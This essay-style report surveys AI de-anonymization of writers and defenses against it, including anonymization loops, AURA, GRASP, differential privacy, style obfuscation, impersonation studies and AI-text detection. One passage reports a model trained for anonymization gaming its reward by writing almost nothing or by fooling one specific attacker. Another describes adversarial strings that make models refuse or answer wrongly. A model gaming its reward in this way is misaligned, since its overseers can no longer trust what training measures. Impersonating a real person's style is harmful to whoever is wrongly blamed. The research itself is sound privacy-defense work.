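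Detectors can also fail without any deliberate evasion. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) reports that in an earlier, related task, some features separated the classes by more than 1.5 standard deviations in the training data but never appeared in texts from a different domain. These features depended on the habits of particular AI models, so a detector that relied on them would have done well only until somebody switched models. The team dropped them and kept 44 features that work in any genre, such as the variety of the vocabulary.

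### Fixed and adaptive opponents

An opponent is adaptive if it changes its methods after studying the system it faces. A defense tested only against fixed opponents may look stronger than it is, and the voice contests suggest how much stronger. Seven systems faced the organizers' attacker and then attackers that competing teams had built to attack them. Against the teams' attackers, the systems' measured protection fell by between a quarter and nearly half.

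That probably underestimates the usual gap. The organizers' attacker had already been trained on anonymized speech, whereas PAN's verifiers had not been adapted to obfuscation. Concealment should also become less effective when an unaware opponent is replaced by an aware one, and the Attacker Challenge did not measure that effect. The evidence also comes from speech, and no published contest has repeated the comparison for text.

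Raytheon BBN's best rewriting raised the equal error rate from 3.4% to 20.6%. If adaptive opponents reduced the 20.6% rate by the same proportions as in the voice contest, it would fall to between 11.5% and 15.4%. The author would still be harder to identify than without the rewriting, but the rewriting would lose between 30% and just over half of its benefit.

Testing against a fixed attacker can also rank anonymizers incorrectly. An anonymizer that disturbs the features this attacker uses will beat one that hides the speaker better overall. The choice of opponent matters even when neither side adapts. *Keep It Private* (2024), which tests a method for rewriting online comments, finds that privacy tools as a whole defeat attribution models much more often than verification models.

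Results against opponents that don't adapt are still informative for someone who is likely to face that kind of opponent. A jealous ex-partner who pastes quietreed's posts into a chatbot is unlikely to train a model on the output of her rewriting software. An intelligence agency might, and the HIATUS teams have in effect been paid to learn how. So before relying on a published score, a user needs to know what kind of opponent it was measured against.

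The order of moves at PAN also differed from real life. The identifying side usually moves last, but at PAN the obfuscators did, against verifiers up to five years old. The Attacker Challenge had the identifying side move last, but its attackers had an advantage because they knew which software had produced each recording. An investigator reading a rewritten forum post would have to guess the software.

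The organizers tentatively scheduled another VoicePrivacy contest for 2026, which would give the anonymizers a chance to respond.

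## Can AI remove the details that give a person away?

The obfuscators in PAN's contests tried to disguise writing style. Quietreed gives away at least as much by what she writes about, and anonymization is meant to hide those details. Organizations that publish text have mostly anonymized it with software that finds and masks names, addresses and phone numbers. Microsoft makes two widely used tools of this kind, the open-source Presidio and a language service in its Azure cloud.

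### Why deleting names is not enough

These tools search for words in fixed categories, and many revealing remarks contain none. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero, et al., 2024) quotes a comment about walking by to see "this left shark thing" live after final exams. The phrase refers to a dancer in a shark costume at the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona. The comment contains no place name to delete, but anyone who recognizes the phrase can tell where the commenter lived.

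Removing only some of the clues may achieve nothing. Staab and colleagues give another example, a comment by someone who was nine when the first iPhone came out and is 25 now. Either detail is enough to work out the commenter's age. A traditional score, which measures the share of revealing phrases that a tool removes, would be 50% if the tool deleted one of them. Staab and colleagues therefore judge a text by whether a strong model can still infer the personal information.

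Wen and Li tested how well removing names with Presidio prevents agents that can search the web from identifying people. They used 143 of their invented interviews about real people, choosing only those in which at least one of 12 model setups had already identified the person. After Presidio was applied, the setups' average success rate fell from 75% to 62%, but at least one setup still named the right person in 85% of the interviews. Presidio had changed only 0.42% of the characters, because most of the identifying information was in ordinary phrasing, such as a job description next to a project and a span of years.

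### A guesser and a rewriter

Staab and colleagues propose adversarial anonymization, which uses one model to guess personal facts from a text and another to rewrite it. The guesser tries to infer the same eight kinds of facts as in *Beyond Memorization*, such as age, location and job, and explains its reasoning. The rewriter receives the text and the guesses, and changes the passages that made the guesses possible. The guesser then starts afresh on the new version. The loop ends when the guesser can no longer infer any of the eight, or after a fixed number of rounds.

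Suppose quietreed wants to post this: "Walked home past the golden owls after a late shift in the dispensary. My husband says the bellows on my latest squeezebox wheeze like a goose, so how do I patch a leak?" The post contains no names, so Presidio would probably leave it unchanged.

In the first round, the guesser infers that the author lives in Leeds, because gilded owls decorate the city's Civic Hall. It infers a pharmacy job from "dispensary" and guesses from "husband" that the author is a woman. The rewriter then writes, "Walked home through the city centre after a late shift. My partner says the bellows on my latest squeezebox wheeze like a goose, so how do I patch a leak?" The rewriter may make a detail vaguer but may not invent one, so "husband" can become "partner" but not "wife".

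In the second round, the guesser can no longer name a city or a profession. It still guesses Britain, from the spelling of "centre", and a job with shifts. The rewriter shortens the first sentence to "Walked home after work." The guesser then finds nothing on its list, so the loop stops. The text still mentions the squeezebox, because Quietreed can't ask her question without it and hobbies are not on the list.

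Staab and colleagues tested the loop on 426 profiles of real Reddit users, with GPT-4 in both roles and again as the final attacker. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the facts correctly from the original comments and 66.3% after Azure's tool had masked them. Its accuracy fell to 45.3% after three rounds of the loop and 41.6% after five. A GPT-4 rewriter that worked without the guesses protected people less after five rounds than the full loop did after two.

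Some of the remaining 41.6% reflects stereotyping. In one case the rewriter had removed every mention of the author's sex from a comment about lipstick shades, and the attacker still guessed a woman. The loop was best at hiding the facts that narrow a search most. GPT-4 got 24.6% of cities right after Azure's masking, but only 1.3% after three rounds of the loop. It could still name the country 46% of the time after those rounds, but knowing the country leaves millions of candidates.

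People also preferred the loop's rewritten texts to Azure's, which are full of blanked-out words. In a study with 50 participants, most raters would have posted 93% of the loop's texts in place of the originals, compared with 37% of Azure's. But the loop's texts lost some meaning with each extra round. Raters scored how well they preserved meaning at 0.79 after one round and 0.67 after three, where 1 means full preservation.

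### Anonymizing against a search engine

A fixed list of details to remove can miss one like the squeezebox. An agent with a search engine can use any unusual detail, and an accordion forum is an obvious place to look for quietreed. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* introduces AURA, a system that adapts the list to the text.

AURA first has a web-searching agent try to identify the person. It does this only once, because running the agent in every round would be expensive. A model then turns the clues the agent used into extra categories, such as research area, software or publication history. For quietreed, these would presumably include her hobby. Another model identifies what makes the text valuable to researchers, including its stories, opinions and descriptions of working habits.

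AURA then masks the text. It runs the loop of Staab and colleagues for up to five rounds with the longer list, compares the result with the original, and blanks out every passage that the loop changed, leaving the rest word for word. A cautious data owner could stop here and fill the blanks by hand.

In the reconstruction step, a model writes four alternative sets of replacements for the blanks, aiming for a middle level of detail. Someone who teaches cooking classes at a local Italian supermarket chain should become someone who "works in food education and catering", since "works in a service industry" would be too vague to be useful. Vaguer details protect people because more people fit them. Suppose the north of England has 12 million adults, of whom one in 15 works in healthcare and one in 1,000 repairs old instruments. Then about 800 people fit the blurred version of quietreed's three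 facts, while practically nobody but her fits the original.

Finally, AURA selects one of the four versions. Models check how many listed facts an attacker could still infer from each version, whether it is still too specific in any of five respects, and how much research value it has lost. AURA rejects versions that are too specific in more than two respects, then picks the one that reveals the fewest listed facts, using research value only to break ties.

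### The test on 53 interviews

The researchers tested AURA on the 53 of Anthropic's published interviews for which an earlier agent had found a name that experts could check. Three models with web search then tried to identify the interviewees from each protected version.

To measure what survived, the researchers paired facts about who each interviewee was with facts about what they had said. One pair might link "health services researcher" with a wish to keep valued analytical work away from AI. The last column of the table gives the share of 4,758 such pairs that a model could still recover in full.

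| Protection | Identified by GPT-5.1 | Identified by GPT-5.4-mini | Identified by Gemini 3 Flash | Information kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a model, detailed instructions | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite by a model, brief instructions | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Loop of Staab and colleagues | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, fixed list of eight facts, GPT-4.1 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
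| AURA, adaptive list, GPT-4.1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |
| AURA, adaptive list, Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 7 | 0 | 76.0% |
| AURA, adaptive list, Qwen3.5-35B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |

With the same fixed list and the same underlying model, AURA hid people about as well as the older loop. The three attackers made 32 identifications against AURA and 33 against the loop. The adaptive list cut the total to 10 or 11, so most of the gain in privacy comes from finding out what a searching agent would use. Masking and refilling seem to help preserve information, since AURA kept 72.7% of it and the loop kept 66.3%. That advantage is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 12.7 points.

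Most of the lost information concerns who the interviewees were. In the adaptive version with GPT-4.1, 96.4% of the facts about what people said survived, but only 70.3% of the facts about the people themselves. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because attackers search for facts about a person. The interviews remain nearly as useful for learning how professionals use AI, but may be much less useful for comparing chemists with economists.

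The rewriting also introduces some errors. Human raters found false information in 13% of the AURA passages they judged. One rewrite described a doctoral student close to finishing as someone who had recently completed a research project.

### How far the result carries

The sample of 53 interviews is small, so zero identifications is compatible with a true rate as high as 6.7%, and seven with a true rate anywhere from 5.5% to 25%. Results also vary by chance from run to run. When the researchers repeated attacks on the same day, the outcome changed for up to two of 17 interviews, depending on the model. An attacker who used all three models would identify at least as many people as the best model does alone.

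The three attackers are weaker than the best models of late 2026, and newer tests by Wen and Li suggest that removing details protects less against stronger models. Wen and Li trained a small model to find identifying passages, using records of what earlier attackers had searched for. Deleting those passages changed 2.6% of the characters and lowered the attackers' average success rate from 75% to 35%. GPT-4.1 Mini, an older model, fell from 42% to 11%, losing about three-quarters of its successes. Kimi K3, one of the strongest attackers in the test, fell from 97% to 55%, losing less than half. AURA edits more thoroughly than this, but nobody has published a test of it against these newer attackers.

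Wen and Li also tried replacing true details with plausible false ones. This lowered the attackers' average success rate to 34%, and no attacker identified the interviewee in 44 of the 143 interviews. Some of the reasoning models flagged the resulting contradictions but treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details can also lead an attacker to a stranger, who may then be harmed instead.

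AURA protects only text that its owner can still change, such as a set of interviews before publication or quietreed's next post, so her old posts stay exposed. It also does not check a new post against the old ones, so a post that is safe by itself might give an investigator the one missing detail. Because AURA leaves most of the wording unchanged, it does little to hide the author's style.

### Adding random noise

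Unlike these methods, differential privacy offers a guarantee, because it uses randomness to limit how much any single piece of the input can change the probability of any output. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* also tested DP-MLM, which applies this idea to text one word at a time. For each word, a model scores the possible replacements, and the program draws one at random. A number called ε sets how random the draw is. For any two original words, the probabilities of drawing a given replacement can differ by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more randomness and more privacy.

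| ε | Identified by GPT-5.1 | Identified by GPT-5.4-mini | Identified by Gemini 3 Flash | Information kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 14.1% |
| 50 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 51.2% |
| 100 | 11 | 13 | 3 | 55.2% |
| 140 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 59.3% |

At ε = 10, nobody could identify the interviewees, but the text was gibberish. At ε = 100, the method did worse than every adaptive version of AURA in all four columns.

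The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. At ε = 10, it allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of about 22,000 for each word, and at ε = 50 the factor has 22 digits. Such loose limits rule out almost nothing, so at these settings the protection comes mostly from the garbling. Researchers therefore have to measure it by attacking the text, as they do for the other methods. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) reports a similar loss of quality in chatbot conversations. Every defense it tested that altered the user's words, including DP-MLM, lowered a model's rating of how usable the conversation remained.

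### Tools for a home computer

Quietreed could run the loop through a commercial chatbot. Staab and colleagues put the cost at less than 3.5 cents per comment per round, even with GPT-4. But she would be sending the unprotected text to a company to keep it private. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Look Twice before You Leap*, call this the privacy paradox and look for a version of the loop that runs entirely on the user's machine. They used Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, open models small enough to run in about 4 GB of graphics memory.

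A small model worked badly as both guesser and rewriter. The guesser kept reporting imaginary or trivial leaks, so the rewriter removed more and more of the text. Duan and colleagues added an arbitrator, which grades each guess by how well the text supports it. The rewriter acts only on guesses that pass, and the loop stops when none do. The design relies on small models being better at checking guesses than at making them.

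They tried it on 525 invented Reddit conversations, with a much larger model as the attacker. The attacker inferred 44% of the facts from the original text, 19% after the simple loop and 21% after the version with the arbitrator. The score for preserved meaning, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 3.5 after the simple loop and 7.1 after the version with the arbitrator. Five people who each compared 50 texts preferred the arbitrator's version 88% of the time. On a second collection, of real posts about health, the version with the arbitrator did better on both privacy and meaning.

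A small model can also improve with training. *GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to imitate GPT-4o's anonymization, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes eight versions of each text. A frozen copy of the model attacks each version and rates its usefulness, and training makes the better-scoring versions more likely.

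Much of the final design responds to ways the model exploited its reward. With no limit on length, it learned to write almost nothing, since an empty text leaks nothing. When the reward counted only the attacker's correct guesses, the model kept the clue and reworded it just enough to mislead that particular attacker. A stronger attacker then recovered more of the facts, 43% compared with 38% on the harder texts. The voice contests exposed the same weakness of fixed opponents. The final reward penalizes any confident guess by the attacker, right or wrong, which encourages the model to remove the clue.

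The next table shows results on 723 invented comments that were not in the training data. The attacker was GLM-5, a large model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. For comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rewrote the comments in Staab and colleagues' loop.

| Text | Facts inferred correctly | Overall utility | Meaning preserved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 62.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
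| Loop with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26.0% | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| GRASP, most private | 19.5% | 0.68 | 0.42 |

The utility score is misleadingly high for heavily edited text. It averages three scores, for readability, preserved meaning and the absence of invented claims, so a smooth sentence that says almost nothing still does well on two of them. Duan and colleagues use a similar average, and on their scale a perfectly readable text with nothing invented and the lowest possible score for meaning would get 0.70. The simple loop on a small model got 0.73, though it scored only 3.5 out of 10 for meaning. In GRASP's most private setting the meaning score is 0.42, and on the harder texts it is 0.36.

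A rewrite with GRASP takes 0.64 seconds, and a full round with guessing takes 13.8 seconds, so quietreed could run several rounds on a post in a minute or two. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh warn users not to treat the result as a guarantee. They trained the model on eight kinds of fact, which do not include health, political views or hobbies such as playing the accordion, and they did not test it against agents that can search the web.

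### Text that makes a model refuse

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines a more precise version of the loop with a different kind of defense. In the loop, the researchers measure which words an open model attends to most when it guesses a fact, and give the rewriter those words along with the guesser's reasoning.

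Depending on which model did the rewriting, this lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on invented comments from 71% to 27–28% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 68% to 24–34%. The extra precision mainly helped weaker rewriters. With GPT-4o as the rewriter, the original loop already lowered both attackers' accuracy to about 26%.

Protection varied a lot between facts. Against an older Llama model, the precise loop cut accuracy on location from 74% to 7%, but on sex only from 79% to 53%, and on income from 51% to 41%. Sex and income have few possible answers, so an attacker will often be right by chance, and 53% for sex is close to a coin toss. Location matters more for someone trying to stay unidentified, because knowing that quietreed lives in Leeds rules out about 99% of adults in the United Kingdom, while knowing her sex rules out only half.

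The new defense leaves the facts in place. A program searches by trial and error for a short string of text that makes a model refuse to guess when it is added to the end of a post. Together with the precise loop, this defense cut the accuracy of four open models from around 50% to below 5%, and often to zero. If the attacker guesses at random whenever the model refuses, accuracy is still only about 13–16%.

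Yan and colleagues could not search for such a string on GPT-4o or Gemini because the search needs access to a model's internal probabilities. A string they tuned on three Llama models also worked on two newer ones. Qwen2.5 tended to answer anyway, so they searched instead for a string that steered it to a wrong answer, which cut its accuracy from 58% to 10%.

The added string is weak protection. It does nothing against a human reader, and an attacker who notices it can delete it. Even if nobody deletes it, quietreed would need a string that also works on models released years after she posts. If it fails on one of them, that model can still read about the golden owls and the dispensary in her post.

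## Can AI disguise a writing style, and does the disguise show?

Anonymization hides what a text says about its author's life, but it doesn't change habits of style like quietreed's "whilst" and "Anyway". To hide those, she needs obfuscation, which can be done in two ways.

The person posting as quietreed can flatten her style so that almost anyone might have written the post, for example by changing "whilst" to "while" and cutting "Anyway". Or she can imitate somebody else, such as a talkative regular on the same forum who writes in short, breathless sentences. If flattening works, anyone trying to identify her is left without a name, while successful imitation leads them to the regular, who may get into trouble for her post.

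Both are possible because a language offers many ways to say the same thing. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* lists six versions of one sentence, including "We were at a loss to find a suitable attendant for her" and "We could not find the right care-giver for her". A rewriting program has to replace the author's usual phrasing while keeping the meaning.

### Earlier programs

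The simplest method is to translate a text into another language and back, which changed only a handful of words in the Machine Zone example. Mutant-X, which Mahmood and colleagues published in 2019, makes copies of a text with a few words replaced and runs each copy through an authorship classifier to see how strongly it still points to the true author. It keeps the copies that score lowest while staying close to the original meaning, then changes those further. The final copies mislead that classifier but not necessarily others.

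JAMDEC, a 2024 method for disguising writing style, uses small language models. It picks out a text's keywords, generates many new sentences around them and filters out the poor ones, which changes the text far more than swapping words does. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, compared JAMDEC with newer methods on Reddit posts and found that its output was often repetitive and often dropped the core of what the person had written.

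The leading models of 2026 can rewrite a page fluently and keep most of its meaning, so they avoid much of the garbled text that PAN's obfuscators produced. But that doesn't tell us how much of the author's style remains in the rewrite.

### A rewrite in one pass

Desai and colleagues took the texts from their authorship study, except the ICML reviews, and had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each one twice, with instructions to make the author's style harder to identify while preserving the content. Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 then tried to name each text's author from the original and from each rewrite. The table gives the share of texts whose author each model named correctly, with the two rewrites averaged.

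| Texts | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews contributed by six researchers | 41.2% | 15.6% | 40.7% | 14.9% |
| Published journal reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | 20.1% | 16.3% | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| NLP papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 31.7% | 25.0% |

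Rewriting helped most with the contributed reviews, where it cut accuracy by more than 60%. But that drop mostly measures how well Argon disguised two senior researchers, who wrote about 115 of the 164 reviews that Opus 5.5 had attributed correctly before rewriting. On Reddit, where the comments came from hundreds of users, Opus 5.5 kept about six in ten of its correct answers after rewriting.

Rewriting made the least difference for stories and papers. Opus 5.5 correctly named an author for 41 papers before they were rewritten and 37 afterward. A rewritten paper still describes the same experiments and, unless the rewriter removes citations, cites the same earlier work, some of it by the same authors. A story's subject matter can also help identify its author. When Claude Fable 5.2 identified Joyce Carol Oates as the author of "Lost Child", a story in *The New Yorker*, it cited the clipped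 sentences without subjects and how they went together with the subject matter. A rewriter can complete the sentences, but changing what happens to the child would make it a different story.

Opus 5.5 could still name most familiar authors after their stories were rewritten. Of 34 stories by writers it rated as very familiar, it named the author of 32 before rewriting and 27.5 on average after. A well-known novelist who wants to publish under a pseudonym would gain little from this kind of rewriting.

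The test may overstate how well rewriting disguises a style, because it did not use the strongest available models to name the authors. Fable 5.2 is better at this than Opus 5.5 and might see through more of the rewrites. The test may also understate how well rewriting can work, because the rewriter worked in one pass, without feedback on which passages still gave the author away. In Staab and colleagues' loop for hiding personal facts, the guesser gives that feedback. Quietreed could run such a check herself by asking a model to name the author of her rewritten post and revising it if the model answered "quietreed". Feedback made a large difference in hiding facts, but the test by Desai and colleagues does not show how much it would help in hiding style.

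### Writing as somebody else

People imitated each other's writing long before language models could. Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife, Debbie, while they were traveling, then emailed her family and friends for almost three years, posing as her. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too, but the forensic linguists on the case found that the two used them in grammatically different ways. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) recounts the case and asks whether an AI model would have done better.

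Researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o samples of a person's writing and had it rewrite someone else's text in that person's style. The people it imitated had written emails at the energy company Enron, text messages or tweets. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and versions and voted for the best. Six authorship verifiers then compared each imitation with the imitated person's real writing. Each verifier's score was positive if the evidence favored a single author and negative if it favored two.

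Most scores were negative for every kind of text and instruction. The elaborate procedure worked no better overall than the single sentence. One verifier, AdHominem, mostly gave scores near zero, which are inconclusive. The verifiers' confidence was lowest for emails and highest for tweets.

Some verifiers rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by the wrong person. On the emails, LUAR, the attribution model that Raytheon BBN used to test its obfuscation system, rejected imitations 69% more often. This is partly because LUAR was poor at rejecting genuine emails by other people. It must have rejected no more than about 59% of them, since a rejection rate can't exceed 100%. Zeng and Nini also found that GPT-4o's texts were more varied than those of the people it was imitating, because people return to favorite words and phrases. A file-compression program, which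 saves space by exploiting repetition, could therefore shrink GPT-4o's texts less. Zeng and Nini suggest that some of the verifiers may in effect have been detecting AI writing.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six newer models on Amazon reviews. They chose 100 reviewers with unusually consistent styles, gave each model three reviews by one of them, and had it write a new one about a different kind of product. They used LUAR to measure how much two texts differed in style. An imitation counted as successful if its distance from the target's reviews was below 0.265, the threshold that best separated pairs of reviews by the same person from pairs by different people.

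Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Two OpenAI models and one from DeepSeek never succeeded. Genuine reviews by different people were 0.37 apart on average, and the imitations by every model except Gemini were at least that far from their targets. A typical imitation by these models was therefore no closer to the target's style than a stranger's review.

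Gemini's success came largely from copying. In its 200 reviews written from the simpler instructions, 743 sentences exactly matched a sentence in the samples. When Gupta and Ishihara compared the reviewers' own texts with one another in the same way, they found 58 exact matches. With longer instructions that strongly warned against copying, Gemini still produced 690 matches, and its success rate rose from 29% to 36%. If quietreed used Gemini to write as the forum regular, some of her sentences would be copied from his posts. That might fool a verifier, but anyone who searched for one of those sentences would find the original.

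Alperin and colleagues (2025), whose results Gupta and Ishihara summarize, had reported something quite different. Using open models and more strategic attacks, they fooled verifiers up to 92% of the time when they tried to hide an author and up to 78% when they tried to impersonate one. Several things help to explain the gap:

- The 92% and 78% are the highest rates that Alperin and colleagues reached under any conditions, whereas Zeng and Nini describe how verifiers usually responded.
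- The two 2026 studies deliberately modeled a low-effort attacker who gives a chatbot a few samples. Neither trained a model on the target's writing, although Gupta and Ishihara note that such training works well for producing personalized text.
- The studies used different verifiers, and these vary a lot. AdHominem was often undecided about the same imitations that STAR, a newer neural verifier, firmly rejected.

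Hiding is also easier than impersonation, because someone who only wants to hide can move away from their own style in any direction, while an impersonator has to land close to one particular person's. The two 2026 studies measured only how close the imitations came to their targets. Neither tested whether a verifier would still link an imitation to the person hiding behind it, and Gupta and Ishihara's test had no such person, because the models wrote the reviews from scratch. So an imitation that fails to pass as the forum regular's work could still hide quietreed.

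Whether a disguise works also depends on who is judging it. Gupta and Ishihara cite studies in which human readers failed to notice AI imitations. The regular's friends might believe he wrote a post that a forensic linguist would reject. Newer models may also have an advantage in imitating people whose writing they already recognize. Opus 5.5, for example, attributed its own imitations of some Reddit users to those users, but nobody has tested those imitations with an independent verifier.

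### Sixteen posts at once

Writing habits that a rewriter misses are easier to detect when a person posts often. Ma and colleagues cite a Reddit experiment from *Keep It Private* in which an attribution system put the right author among its top eight guesses 2% of the time with one unaltered comment and 93% of the time with sixteen.

Their own method, AAST, treats a person's posts as a set. A model first turns each post into a more abstract version that keeps its point and its mood. A second model writes several new posts from that version. The program discards the half whose style is closest to the original post, then chooses among the rest by giving each candidate c a score, with a lower score being better:

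L(c) = α × s_partner(c) − (1 − α) × s_crowd(c)

Ma and colleagues divide each person's posts into two bundles, because an attacker would try to match one to the other. s_partner is the similarity in style between the bundle that contains the candidate and the person's other bundle. s_crowd is that first bundle's average similarity to the most similar bundles by other people. The weight α sets how much each term counts. A good candidate makes quietreed's two bundles look less like each other and more like her neighbors' bundles, so the method imitates a crowd instead of one person. Among candidates with nearly equal scores, the program picks the one that shares the fewest short runs of characters with the other bundle.

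They tested the method on 250 Reddit users who had written about financial hardship and on 250 bloggers. When each bundle held at least eight unaltered Reddit posts, the attack always ranked the right account in its top eight. The next table shows how well attacks did on bundles of sixteen rewritten posts. The verification columns give the chance that the attack scores two bundles by one person as more alike than two bundles by different people. Random guessing would give 50%.

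| Rewriting method | Blogs, right account in top eight | Reddit, verification | Blogs, verification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Keep It Private* | 94.0% | 92.6% | 85.3% |
| JAMDEC | 83.6% | 81.4% | 73.3% |
| AAST, better of two versions | 61.4% | 64.1% | 68.6% |
| Guessing | 3.2% | 50% | 50% |

AAST did best, but 61.4% is still about nineteen times the rate expected from guessing. With a single post per bundle on Reddit, the figure was 2.9%, no better than chance. Even a method designed for sets of posts therefore protects much less as the number of posts grows.

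AAST chooses its candidates with a version of LUAR, which was also the attacker in the first column, so its results there could be inflated. Ma and colleagues checked this with an older kind of attack that counts character sequences. On Reddit, the attack's verification score was 71.6% against AAST, 84.2% against *Keep It Private* and 90.1% against JAMDEC, so AAST kept its advantage. They did not test an attacker who knew about the method and had trained on its output, the kind that greatly reduced the measured protection of the voice anonymizers.

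A more basic problem for quietreed is that the program rewrote both bundles in the main test, while her old posts are already public in her own words. Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to her position. It used the tweets and articles of 500 journalists, and an attacker tried to match rewritten tweets to untouched articles by the same person, or rewritten articles to untouched tweets. The attacker's first choice was right between 0.9% and 2.2% of the time, well above the 0.2% expected from guessing but far too low to be much use. However, the journalists' tweets and articles were very different kinds of writing, and quietreed's old and new posts are all forum posts about accordions.

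Ma and colleagues warn that making a writer's style resemble that of their neighbors may also increase the chance that someone mistakes another user for the author, especially in a small community. They recommend that anyone who deploys the method watch for false attributions concentrated on particular people.

### Detecting the rewrite

Rewriting a post with AI may hide quietreed's style but make the post sound like a chatbot. Desai and colleagues tested how often AI writing is recognizable, using 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, including student essays, peer reviews, news and fiction. They asked the models who had written the prose and, separately, who had come up with the ideas. They then compared the answers with those of trained detectors, including Pangram 4.1, a commercial product. One member of the team works for its maker, Pangram Labs.

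The best systems almost never mistook human writing for AI writing. Of 9,687 English documents by people, Pangram flagged none as AI-written and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Zero errors in a sample this size is consistent with a true error rate of up to about three in 10,000. The two systems also caught about 97% of the fully AI-written texts. The models might have seen some of these public test documents in training, but their accuracy on 200 stories that appeared after their training cutoffs was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction.

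A disguised post has a person's ideas in an AI's words. On a smaller sample of 294 documents of this kind, Fable 5.2 identified the prose as AI-written 81% of the time and classified the ideas as human 99% of the time, so it got both right for at least four in five documents. But this combination is weak evidence that someone is hiding, because it also appears when a student or a writer unsure of their English has a chatbot tidy up a draft.

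The 81% probably understates how visible a thorough disguise would be, because the category includes any text that has been through a model, however lightly edited. In the lightest edits from one collection, the model had changed a median of only 2% of the words. Somebody who rewrites a post to hide their style changes much more than that. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only when the editing passes a certain threshold, so Desai and colleagues did not score it on this category.

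Models can also often identify which company's AI wrote a text. Earlier systems had to choose from a list. In *Two Birds with One Stone*, Rao, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to choose among six to eight models, and found it much easier to train a program to distinguish ChatGPT from a person than from GPT4All, another chatbot. Desai and colleagues collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies and asked which company's model wrote each one, without giving a list of options.

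| Model doing the naming | Texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models | Texts by eight other companies' models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% |

The explanations accompanying the best models' answers mention habits much like those that can identify human writers. They describe Claude as having a dry wit and putting spaces around its dashes, and Gemini as tending to use clichés and mix curly and straight quotation marks.

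The near-perfect figures in the first column are recall, and precision was much lower. Fable 5.2 was right 51% of the time when it answered "Anthropic" and 39% of the time when it answered "OpenAI", because it also gave those answers for many texts from other companies. It attributed nearly everything by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, which Desai and colleagues connect to reports that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Claude's output. Precision would be higher if most of the AI text came from the three big companies.

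It is less clear that anyone could identify the maker of a rewriting tool from its output. The 34 models composed their texts from a short brief, whereas a rewriter starts with someone else's sentences. According to the title of a 2026 paper by Shan, Lee and Hao, which Desai and colleagues cite, AI writers have a consistent stylometric footprint but AI editors do not. If the maker can be identified, anyone with legal powers would know which company might have a record of the original post. Quietreed can avoid that risk by running an open model on her own computer.

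### Hiding the person, showing the machine

Text written almost entirely by AI is very hard to trace to a person. In the study by Desai and colleagues, Pangram labeled 770 of the 1,559 published journal reviews as AI-generated, and the models identified the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of these. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 3.5% of them, compared with 23.8% of the reviews labeled mixed and 45.4% of those labeled human.

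These groups differ in more than their prose. Reviewers who have a chatbot write their reviews may be less prominent than those who don't, and a model with little information about them would fail to identify them however they wrote. In many of the AI-generated reviews, the opinions may also come from the AI, so the text would contain nothing that identifies the reviewer. The rewriting test avoids the first problem by comparing the same reviews before and after rewriting. Among reviews that Pangram had not already labeled AI-generated, rewriting lowered Opus 5.5's accuracy from 35.8% to about 25%. A reviewer who keeps their own opinions and changes only the words gets much less protection than the 1% to 4% suggests.

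The risk of using AI to disguise one's writing depends on where one is writing. Schools and journals may have rules against AI-written prose, so a reviewer who uses a model only to hide from an angry author may appear to have broken them. Even a false accusation can do harm. In May 2026 critics accused a contender for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, and *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether this was true. The accusation did not stick, and the story won the overall prize. A reviewer under suspicion could point out that models are good at recognizing human ideas in AI prose, but an editor would still have to accept disguise as a good reason for using AI.

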